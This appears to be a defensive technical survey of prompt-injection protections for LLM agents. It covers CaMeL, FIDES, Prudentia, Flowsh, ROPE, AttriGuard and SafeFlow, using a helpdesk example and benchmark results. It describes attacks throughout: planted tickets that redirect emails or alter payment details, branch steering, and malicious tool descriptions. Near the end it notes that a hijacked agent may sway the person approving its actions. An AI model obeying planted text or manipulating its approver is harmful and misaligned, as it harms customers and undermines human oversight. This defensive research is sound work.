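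If a customer asks the helpdesk to email her a summary of her latest ticket, the process would be:

1. The privileged model asks for the ticket. The controller fetches it, stores it as variable 1 and tells the model only the variable's name.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of variable 1. The controller gives the text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as variable 2.
3. The privileged model asks to email variable 2 to the customer. The controller inserts the summary and sends it.

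The privileged model never receives the ticket or the summary, so neither can cause it to add a step. Willison allowed one exception, for output that the controller can verify, such as a choice from a fixed set of categories. He called his own proposal "pretty bad" because it would be complicated to build and worse to use. A single mistake that let untrusted text reach the privileged model would undo the protection.

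The pattern leaves a gap for data-flow injection, since a planted ticket can still make the quarantined model return the attacker's email address.

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind identified this gap in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) and designed CaMeL to close it. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that the privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. A custom interpreter runs the program and tracks which variables each value came from. An address extracted from an untrusted ticket therefore also counts as untrusted.

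*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL tags each value with its sources and permitted readers. Each tool has a policy, a Python function that checks the tags on the arguments and allows or denies the call. The helpdesk's policy could deny an email to an address taken from a ticket, or ask the customer to confirm it.

The survey *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while keeping task performance comparable. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) puts its completion rate at 67%. *AgentSys* (2026), *SecureClaw* (2026) and *Kairos* (2026) each reran CaMeL to compare it with their own defences. All three confirmed its security but found that it completed far fewer tasks.

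| Rerun | Attack success rate | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| *AgentSys* | 0% | 33% |
| *SecureClaw* | 0% (0 of 629) | 31% |
| *Kairos* | 0.4% | 37% |

Without attacks, CaMeL completed about 30% of tasks in each of the first two reruns. The researchers were testing a competitor, and the *SecureClaw* comparison needed an adapter to connect CaMeL to the benchmark, so CaMeL's developers might have got better results. The *AgentSys* rerun also used GPT-4o-mini, a small and old model, although CaMeL depends on the planner writing a correct program before it has seen any data. The size of the loss is therefore uncertain, but completion rates were low in three separate reruns, so "comparable" is hard to accept as a general description.

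In systems with several agents, most of the loss comes from protecting each agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that extending CaMeL's tracking across the agents usually added only a little to that loss. The extension addresses unprotected handoffs like the one that leaked applicants' details in their Slack example.

### FIDES

CaMeL's planner writes its program without seeing any tool results. FIDES lets its planner work step by step and hides only data that would make the planner's context label stricter. If the helpdesk reads a ticket, for example, the planner could see the number and date while the ticket's text stays in a variable. The planner can pass the variable to a tool or have a quarantined model process it.

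The assistant can't plan some tasks without knowing what the text contains. For example, it may need to know whether a ticket asks for a refund before it can choose a tool. FIDES lets the planner open the variable, but doing so makes the context untrusted. Costa and colleagues propose a safer alternative called constrained inspection. The quarantined model reads the ticket and can return only yes, no, or one item from a fixed list. The planner sees only that answer.

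The label then also records the answer's type. A yes or no carries at most one bit of information, and a choice among four categories carries at most two, which is too little to hold an instruction or a customer's address. Developers can decide that such an answer is safe to act on even though it came from an untrusted ticket, while still restricting free text.

The table shows completion rates on AgentDojo without attacks, using GPT-4o.

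| Setting | Basic agent, no policies | Basic agent, with policies | FIDES, with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack | 93% | 20% | 48% |

FIDES recovered some of the performance lost to the policies, averaging 50% against 42% for the basic agent with the same policies. Its advantage grew to 16 percentage points with o1, a stronger reasoning model. Travel was the exception with GPT-4o, because many of the travel tools could run in an untrusted context anyway, so hiding text brought little benefit, and GPT-4o often handled the variables badly.

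In the security test, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic agent without policies and 21 against FIDES without policies. With policies, none succeeded against either. AgentDojo's automatic scoring had counted three successes against FIDES with policies, but Costa and colleagues checked them by hand and excluded them. They did not count an attack as a success if the policy had blocked the call, if it permitted the action, or if the attack only altered some text. The zero therefore means that no attack broke the policies. An attack that put a false statement into a permitted message would not count.

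Costa and colleagues left constrained inspection out of these tests because they found that most AgentDojo tasks didn't need it, so the results don't show how well it works.

### Planning around the policies

FIDES's planner has no information about the limits that the code will enforce, so it sometimes opens a variable unnecessarily, and the code then blocks its next call. Kolluri and colleagues built a successor, Prudentia, which gives its planner the labels and the limits. Before opening a variable, the planner must write down why it needs to and which tools it expects to use afterwards.

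Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of text, which changes its label from untrusted to trusted. If an email contains ten tasks, one endorsement can replace ten separate approvals. The agent decides when to ask, but it can't endorse text on its own.

Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier tests treated these defences unfairly. Many commercial agents ask a person to approve every consequential action, but the benchmarks compare an unprotected agent that acts freely with a protected agent that gets no approvals. The researchers propose counting how many tasks an agent completes without help and how many approvals it needs for the rest. These are their results on AgentDojo with GPT-5 at high reasoning effort.

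| Agent | Completed with no approvals | Completed with unlimited approvals | Approvals needed across all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, asks before every consequential action | 35% | 72% | 52 |
| Basic with labels | 43% | 72% | 40 |
| FIDES | 57% | 79% | 41 |
| Prudentia | 73% | 80% | 7 |

This answers the complaint about lost tasks well for companies that would otherwise require approvals, but less well for a helpdesk where no one is available to approve anything. The relevant comparison there is 73% for Prudentia against 72% for a basic agent acting freely, which is still a strong result for a system that enforces policies.

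The improvement depends on the model. With GPT-4o, Prudentia completed 43% of tasks without approvals, compared with 50% for FIDES. It also cost about four to six cents per task, four to ten times as much as the basic agent with labels.

In the AgentDojo comparison, the researchers assumed that a person would reject every malicious call, so no attack could succeed. They did run attacks in a separate test on simulated GitLab and Reddit sites. The attacks diverted the basic agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the site and the model, but never diverted Prudentia. Prudentia also needed no approvals in this test, but the user's tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, so the planner never needed to read untrusted text.

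### Flowsh

Labels are easy to apply to a tool like "send email", because the developers know in advance what a call will do. A shell is harder to label because it lets an agent run almost any command on a computer. A short command can start a program that reads hundreds of files and contacts several websites.

Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *FLOWSH*, deal with this by watching what each command does. Flowsh runs the command in an isolated environment and records the files it opens and the sites it contacts. The command's label is

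ℓ(command) = ℓ(context) ⊔ ℓ(arguments) ⊔ ℓ(files opened) ⊔ ℓ(sites contacted)

Flowsh holds file changes in a separate layer until the command finishes, then applies them if the label permits. It checks network requests before they leave because it can't undo them. It also stores each file's label with the file, so the restrictions still apply in a later session. The helpdesk could do the same with notes in customer records.

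Kim and colleagues tested Flowsh in November 2026 with GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office and software tasks and on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks. For the attack tests, they assumed the worst case, in which the attacker takes full control of the model as soon as it reads the planted text. The lax sandbox in the table allows everything, and the standard one limits network access and protects certain files.

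| Measure | Lax sandbox | Standard sandbox | Flowsh |
|---|---|---|---|
| **With a perfect approver** | | | |
| Office and software tasks completed | 96% | 76% | 88% |
| Approvals per completed task | 6.7 | 5.7 | 1.2 |
| Terminal-Bench tasks completed | 78% | 64% | 68% |
| Approvals per completed task | 9.7 | 10.0 | 0.4 |
| **With no approvals** | | | |
| Attack success rate | 100% | 8% | 0% |
| Office and software tasks completed | 94% | 76% | 59% |
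| Terminal-Bench tasks completed | 78% | 65% | 62% |

The perfect approver rejected every attack and accepted everything else, but real people do worse. Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that users approve about 93% of Claude Code's permission requests and pay less attention as the requests accumulate. Fewer requests should help users stay attentive, but no one has tested whether people make better decisions with the information Flowsh provides.

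Without approvals, Flowsh completed all 24 runs that involved only trusted data or only public data, but just 6 of the 27 that combined untrusted text with private information. The helpdesk combines the two whenever it reads a stranger's ticket alongside a customer's record. Unless its developers can keep ticket text away from the planner, they will probably need a person's approval for many such requests.

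Flowsh also made tasks take 17% to 34% longer and use 17% to 55% more tokens than the lax sandbox.

### The work of labelling

All these systems depend on someone supplying correct labels. In the FIDES tests, Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A company has no such list of attacks for its own data. It can infer an email's readers from its sender and recipients, as Costa and colleagues suggest, but the recipients may have since shown it to others.

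Coarse labels are easier to maintain but cause more false alarms. Flowsh gives one label to everything from GitHub, although GitHub carries both a company's own code and comments from strangers. It also counts a file as read if a command merely opens it. Kim and colleagues suggest that login credentials could help, since a credential's access rights indicate what private data a request could retrieve. They haven't built this yet.

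Policies also need upkeep. CaMeL's designers acknowledge that users have to write and maintain its rules. Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, warn that an organisation with hundreds of tools could end up with duplicated and inconsistent policy functions, and recommend keeping shared rules in a central system. FIDES needed only three general policies for AgentDojo. Kolluri and colleagues think requiring a trusted decision or a permitted reader is enough for most practical tools. That would keep the rules short, but developers would still have to label each new source and decide which limits apply to each new tool.

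A classifier could save effort by marking a document as trusted when it finds no injected instruction. Costa and colleagues mention this option but warn that it can weaken the guarantee, because an attack that the classifier missed would then be labeled trusted.

### Tasks that no policy can save

Better planning can't recover every task lost to policy enforcement. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that the TypeGuard system completed 15 of AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks without policy enforcement and 8 with it, while CaMeL completed 7 with enforcement. TypeGuard's designers observed that many of these tasks need data flows that no secure policy would allow. Some of the banking tasks have a similar problem, because the user asks the agent to read a file and follow whatever instructions it contains.

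User endorsement makes many of these tasks possible again. In *The LLMbda Calculus*'s own tests on the banking tasks, it also measurably reduced security, because an endorsed document can still contain an attack. The helpdesk's developers would have to decide who may endorse a ticket. The customer can confirm her own new phone number, but she can't judge whether a stranger's ticket is trustworthy.

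### Attacks that labels don't stop

An attack can stay within these limits and still do harm. If the rules allow untrusted text in an email's body, a planted ticket can make the quarantined model write a false or empty summary, which the assistant will send to the right customer. Costa and colleagues recommend requiring trusted text in the body as well when accuracy matters, but the assistant could then no longer send ticket summaries. Rules about where individual arguments come from can be more selective, and they belong with the checks on each call.

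Constrained answers limit how much information gets through, but changing a single bit can still do harm. If a planted ticket changes "refund due: no" to "yes", the company pays a refund it doesn't owe. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* calls a similar attack branch steering: false information about what is on the screen leads an agent down a path that its plan permits but the user didn't want. Extra checks reduced this problem but didn't eliminate it. In the same study, agents kept up to 57% of their original performance when the two models were separated, so developers of such agents give up substantial performance and still face some risk.

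Private information can also leak through what an agent does, even if no message contains it. Suppose the assistant emails an outside supplier only when a customer's balance is overdue. Even if the email is blank, the supplier learns that the balance is overdue. FIDES tracks direct copying and doesn't prevent this. Costa and colleagues argue that full protection would be too restrictive, because it would essentially ban an agent from taking visible actions after reading anything private. Tallam and Miller point to related leaks through the number of times a program repeats an action, the errors it produces and the time it takes. They suggest capping repetitions and handling successes and failures the same way.

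CaMeL's policies also apply to one call at a time, so they can't easily express a rule about the whole run, such as closing every ticket the assistant opens. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, checks the planner's program against such rules before any tool runs and sends it back for repair if it fails. It simplifies loops to make the check possible, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

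FIDES and Prudentia also treat tool descriptions as trusted. A malicious description like those in the ToolHijacker experiments would enter the planner's context labeled as trusted, and the rules would treat the resulting decision as if the user had made it. A company that lets its agents use public tools would therefore need to review the descriptions itself, or label them as untrusted and accept the restrictions that follow.

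## Validating a tool call before it runs

Labels limit what untrusted text can influence, but the helpdesk still needs to decide whether to run each call that the model writes. A gate is a program that makes this decision by running a series of checks on the proposed call, then either passing it to the tool or rejecting it. The gate belongs directly in front of each sink, so that calls from every agent go through it. The tool must then run exactly the call that passed, because the checks don't cover an argument that a later step rewrites.

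### The order of the checks

Fast checks with exact answers should run first, then checks that need a model's judgement, and finally those that need a person's. Rejecting a call early takes almost no time or compute, and it leaves the person with fewer requests to read.

| Check | Who decides | What it can stop | What can pass it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted transition | Code | A record change during a request for an invoice | An email to the wrong person |
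| Argument types and ranges | Code | A $300 credit when the limit is $100 | A $90 credit in place of a $30 one |
| Origin of each argument | Code | An address that appears only in a ticket | False text in the body of an email |
| Fit with the user's request | Usually a model | An email that the customer didn't ask for | A harmful action that resembles the task |
| Approval of irreversible actions | A person | A mistake that the person notices | Anything that looks routine |

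Suppose a customer asks for last month's invoice, and the search also returns a planted ticket. The model might write the correct email. It might also send the invoice to an address from the ticket, or use the customer's address but copy false payment details from the ticket into the body.

| Check | Correct email | Address from the ticket | False payment details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted transition | Passes: a billing request can end in an email | Passes | Passes |
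| Types and ranges | Passes: one valid address and one real invoice | Passes | Passes |
| Origin | Passes: the address is in her account | **Fails** | Passes: the body can contain any text |
| Fit with the request | Passes | Not reached | Probably passes, because she asked for an invoice |
| Approval | Passes | Not reached | Passes unless the approver notices |

The later checks might also have missed the stranger's address, because sending an invoice fits the request and an approver could mistake the address for her accountant's. The false payment details could pass all five checks. The developers can prevent that attack by having code, rather than the model, write the body of invoice emails from a template.

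Range checks work better when code compares a value with a trusted record. A fixed limit of $100 allows a $90 credit even if the customer's duplicate charge was smaller. Code can block that credit by checking it against the duplicate charge in the billing system.

### Permitted transitions

A transition rule lists which tools or agents can come next, and the simplest rules are fixed in advance. Badhe and colleagues, for example, count a call as unauthorised if it uses a tool outside the list that a skill has declared. AppOmni recommends small teams for ServiceNow agents, which similarly limits the agents that can come next. An attack can still redirect a team, but only towards actions that its members can perform.

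Transition rules, like lists of allowed tools, can be stricter if the system writes them for each request before the agent reads any outside text. IPIGuard does this by working out which tools depend on which others and enforcing an order, although the agent can still use read-only tools. He et al. tested it on AgentDojo against four kinds of prewritten attack.

| Model | Attack success rate, undefended | Attack success rate, IPIGuard | Tasks completed without attack, undefended | Tasks completed without attack, IPIGuard | Time per task, undefended | Time per task, IPIGuard |
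|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9% | 3.4% | 57.6% | 73.9% | 11 seconds | 103 seconds |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5% | 2.2% | 59.8% | 57.6% | 14 seconds | 52 seconds |

Gemini completed more tasks with IPIGuard partly because the plan stopped it from pausing to ask the user for the current time.

Planning tool calls in advance works badly when the user's request doesn't specify the steps. In *ROPE*, Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026) asked agents to follow the instructions in an email from a colleague named John. DRIFT, which predicts the sequence of calls from the request, refused a step from John's email because the predicted sequence didn't include it.

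On AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks often require an agent to change its plan, DRIFT reduced the attack success rate with GPT-4o-mini from 49.6% to 3.2%. However, the share of tasks the agent completed when not under attack fell from 46.7% to 18.3%. With Progent, which turns the request into a list of allowed and forbidden calls, the agent completed only 6.7% of tasks, and 14.6% of attacks succeeded.

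### How ROPE decides where an argument may come from

ROPE restricts where the arguments of calls can come from, but not the order of the calls. The right restriction depends on the request. If a user asks an agent to reply to the address in Maria's email, an address from that email is correct, but the same address is suspicious if the user asks for a copy of an invoice. A single rule for both requests would either block the first or allow a mistake in the second.

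ROPE has a one-time setup and three steps for each request:

1. During setup, developers list every tool that changes something or sends data out. They mark the arguments that could cause harm and give each one a default rule.
2. For each request, a model chooses which rules to change and identifies the sources that the user named. It reads the request, the default rules and trusted account facts, but no retrieved text.
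3. As the agent works, code records where each piece of text came from. It relies on evidence from the platform, such as an authenticated sender, and ignores what the text claims about itself.
4. Before a call runs, code compares each marked argument with its rule.

These are the main rules, with uses that follow the researchers' own defaults where the helpdesk has a similar tool.

| Rule | Values it accepts | Possible use in the helpdesk |
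|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Those in the user's request or identity | A new phone number |
| Sourced | The same, plus those from an authenticated source that the user named | The recipient of an email |
| Record | Those in the request, the user's identity or the user's own records | The order to refund |
| Fixed | Only values that the model chose from the request in step 2 | A record that the customer named |
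| Explicit | None, unless step 2 sets a fixed value | The account to delete |
| Free | Any | The body of an email |

In symbols, ROPE's condition is

allow f(x) if xₚ ∈ Adm(π(f, p)) for every marked argument p

Here f is the tool, xₚ is the value of argument p, π(f, p) is the rule for that argument in this request, and Adm gives the values that the rule accepts. The rules stay the same throughout the task, but the set of accepted values grows as the agent reads more text from trusted sources. The agent can use an address that it finds partway through the task if the address comes from a trusted source.

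The final comparison doesn't use a model, so rewording a planted ticket can't change whether ROPE accepts a particular address, though the rewording can still affect which calls the agent attempts.

This protection depends on accurate records of origin, a complete list of risky arguments, and keeping untrusted values out of trusted fields. If a ticket's author could get an address saved in a customer's account, ROPE would later accept that address as the customer's own. Ma and colleagues therefore require anything an agent writes to a trusted field to pass a rule at least as strict as the rules for using that field later. The helpdesk could treat the account's email field as trusted, but not the free-text notes beside it.

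### ROPE's results on AgentDyn

Ma and colleagues tested whether choosing rules for each request helps by replacing that step with three fixed policies. They ran GPT-4o-mini on AgentDyn's 60 tasks and 560 attack cases, using a prewritten attack.

| Where arguments may come from | Tasks completed without attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 46.7% | 49.6% |
| Anywhere in the environment | 35.0% | 30.6% |
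| The default rules only | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| The user's request only | 18.3% | 0.0% |
| ROPE, with rules chosen for each request | 36.7% | 0.3% |

ROPE completed only one more task than the permissive policy, which accepted values from anywhere, so the two were about equally useful. But only two attacks succeeded against ROPE, while nearly a third succeeded against the permissive policy. ROPE completed seven more tasks than the default rules alone and 11 more than the strictest policy, but six fewer than the undefended agent.

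With three other models, 0.2% or 0.3% of attacks succeeded against ROPE. Agents using ROPE completed 22% to 45% of tasks, compared with 37% to 65% for undefended agents. Agents using CaMeL completed none of AgentDyn's tasks with any of the four models.

In the adaptive test, an automated attacker rewrote each injection over six rounds in response to the defence. The attack success rate against ROPE was 0.2% with GPT-4o-mini, 0.0% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.2% with Qwen3-235B. The same method raised the success rate against DRIFT with Qwen3-235B from 7.1% to 28.5%. However, it succeeded less often than the prewritten attack against undefended GPT-4o-mini (37.0% against 49.6%), so it wasn't always a harder test. ROPE's final check doesn't depend on the wording of untrusted text, which is a stronger reason to expect it to resist rewording.

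ROPE did less well on AgentDojo, where 3.7% to 4.6% of prewritten attacks succeeded. Across both benchmarks and all models, there were 51 successes:

- In 23, the agent's reply recommended a hotel that the planted text had promoted. ROPE doesn't check replies.
- In 21, harmful content went to a destination that ROPE had correctly accepted, such as a phishing link sent to a colleague the user had named.
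- In seven, the user had left a risky argument to text that an attacker could edit.

The helpdesk email with false payment details belongs with the second group.

ROPE also blocks some legitimate calls. In one test without an attack, a user asked an agent to download an electricity bill and pay it. The account number for the payment appeared only in the bill, which ROPE couldn't trace to an authenticated source, so it refused the payment. ROPE had refused at least one call in 96 of the 215 tasks that failed without an attack. In 83 of those, the correct value appeared only in text that an attacker could have written. ROPE didn't cause most of the other failures, since the undefended agent failed those tasks too.

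The quality of the model that chooses the rules matters. Ma and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 in the main tests. With three cheaper models, 1.6% to 5.8% of attacks succeeded, because those models relaxed the default rules more often. When they blocked any change that relaxed a default, the rate fell to zero for all four models. The agent then completed only 15% to 18% of tasks with the cheaper models, but still completed 36.7% with Opus. A company that can afford a strong model for this step could therefore add the restriction with little loss in completed tasks, at least on tasks like these.

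### AttriGuard and the cause of a call

An argument can come from an acceptable source even when an attacker caused the call. Suppose a customer asks about one refund, and a planted ticket leads the assistant to cancel another of her orders. The order number comes from her own records, so an origin rule might accept it. To catch this, the gate has to check whether the call follows from her request.

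He and colleagues' AttriGuard tests this by running the model a second time:

1. The agent proposes a call in the normal way.
2. Another model rewrites the retrieved text to weaken its commands but keep its facts. For example, it changes direct orders into statements about what the text says.
3. The agent decides on its next action again, with the same request and earlier actions but the rewritten text.
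4. AttriGuard compares the two results. If the second run doesn't contain the same tool, it blocks the call. If the tool is the same but the arguments differ, a model judges whether the original call still fits the request.

The researchers define the influence of retrieved text on a call c as

CE(c) = log p(c | H) − log p(c | H⁰)

Here p(c | H) is the probability of the call given the real history, and p(c | H⁰) is its probability when the retrieved text supplies information but no extra pressure to act. A large value suggests that the text caused the call. These probabilities usually aren't available for commercial models, so AttriGuard uses the second run as a rough substitute.

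On AgentDojo, no prewritten attack succeeded against AttriGuard with either of the two models in the main comparison. When there were no attacks, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 67% of tasks with AttriGuard and 58% without it, while Llama 3.3 70B completed 54% with it and 60% without it. CaMeL also stopped every attack, but the models completed only 37% to 38% of tasks with it.

He et al. had removed 62 of the benchmark's 944 attack cases as outside AttriGuard's scope, including those in which the user let untrusted text decide what to do. AttriGuard's result of zero therefore doesn't mean that it can handle such requests, which also cause trouble for ROPE.

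The adaptive test used 61 randomly chosen cases and allowed up to 200 attempts on each. The attacker knew how AttriGuard worked and could see which calls it blocked. Attacks succeeded in four cases with Gemini (6.6%) and six with Llama (9.8%). On the same cases with Gemini, three other defences failed 30% to 82% of the time. But this test used a stronger form of rewriting than the main experiments, so it doesn't show how the default version would perform.

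The second run roughly triples the average time per task, from 11.5 to 32.4 seconds with Gemini and from 14.2 to 41.2 seconds with Llama. It also about doubles the number of tokens Llama uses.

Giving the agent only the rewritten text, without the comparison, also stopped every attack in a test with GPT-4.1-mini. However, the agent completed 62% of tasks, compared with 71% with the comparison, because rewriting can remove details that the agent needs.

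AttriGuard may still miss a data-flow injection that contains no command. If a ticket lists the wrong address for invoices, the rewriting should preserve that claim, and both runs could produce the same email. An origin check would catch the address, so the two checks cover different weaknesses. However, Ma and colleagues did not include AttriGuard in their comparison, and combining them would be slower than using ROPE alone.

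### Holding back irreversible actions

A gate that checks calls one at a time may release an email before a later step reveals why it was dangerous. SafeFlow, by Dai and colleagues, lets reversible steps run but holds back messages to outsiders, destructive changes and commands that need special privileges. Once it has examined every step, it uses fixed rules to trace how data reached each held action and to decide whether to release it. SafeFlow releases the action only if the task needs it and its target is authorised, and otherwise discards it. A model can supply evidence about a step, but its explanation can't remove a warning label.

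The helpdesk could prepare a record change and an email, then check them together before carrying out either. If the change replaces the customer's address and the email sends her invoice to the new one, the check would show the connection.

SafeFlow made attacks succeed far less often, but it also wrongly blocked 4.6% to 7.2% of harmless workflows, compared with 0.8% to 2.2% for the undefended system. Dai and colleagues also tested attacks designed to hide the evidence SafeFlow uses. These succeeded 21% to 25% of the time, compared with an average of 12.7% in the main tests. Attacks that disguised a tool or its target succeeded most often.

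More detailed rules, with 14 kinds of label instead of four, cut the share of attacks that got through from 22.1% to 8.9%, but raised false alarms from 5.4% to 7.4%. The workflows had only three to ten nodes, so these results may not apply to agents that work for hours.

An assistant can't hold every tool call until the end of a task. If it has to email a customer and read her answer before it can continue, holding the email would stop the task. Developers could divide such a task into two workflows and check each one, but the second check would need the labels from the first.

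### Human approval

Some actions will pass every automatic check and still be too serious to run without a person's consent. ServiceNow's supervised mode requires that consent, and AppOmni recommends it for any tool that can change records or send email.

In AppOmni's demonstration, an administrator asked an agent to categorise a ticket. Supervised mode would have shown a request to copy another ticket's contents into the one being categorised, which an attentive administrator would have good reason to question. However, if a company turns on a setting that is off by default, an agent with even one autonomous tool runs all its tools without supervision. AppOmni says that supervision drastically reduces the risk, but it doesn't report how often reviewers caught an attack.

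The main objection to asking users for approval is that they approve too readily. Claude Code users approved 93% of requests, but most requests were presumably legitimate, so the rate doesn't by itself show how many approvals were mistakes. Still, those users paid less attention over time, which is a good reason not to rely on approval as the only safeguard.

The agent may also influence the person checking it. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, lists "human-agent trust exploitation" among the ten main risks of agents. Auth0, which sells login software, summarises this as using an agent's humanlike and persuasive qualities to lead people into unsafe actions. If a planted ticket has influenced the agent, it may also have influenced the agent's explanation of why an email is necessary.

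Code should therefore generate the approval request from the actual tool call. For the invoice email, the request could show the recipient, the attached file and a warning that the address came from a stranger's ticket. An approver who saw only "Send invoice to customer" would be unlikely to notice the problem. The customer can judge whether an address is hers, but a staff member should decide on actions that affect other people's records.

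### What official guidance recommends

On May 1, 2026, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. According to Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), it was the five countries' first joint cybersecurity guidance specifically about agentic AI systems.

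CyberScoop reports that the agencies want a person to approve high-impact actions, and system designers, not the agent, to decide which actions those are. If the agent decided, a prompt injection could cause it to skip approval. The agencies also recommend giving each agent a verified identity and short-lived credentials. A gate could use the identity to apply different transition rules to the helpdesk's follow-up agent and tool selection step. The agencies acknowledge that security practice has not fully caught up with agents, so following the guidance doesn't guarantee safety.

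OWASP (2025) bases its list of risks partly on known incidents, such as EchoLeak, in which an attacker hijacked an agent's goal. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes OWASP's principle of "least agency", which means giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, limited tasks. The recommended measures include strict input validation, minimal access rights and human oversight.

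For the helpdesk, least agency could mean removing a capability before designing a check for it. If customers can already change their login address on an account page, the developers could remove that field from the update tool, so an attacker couldn't use a planted ticket to make the assistant change it.
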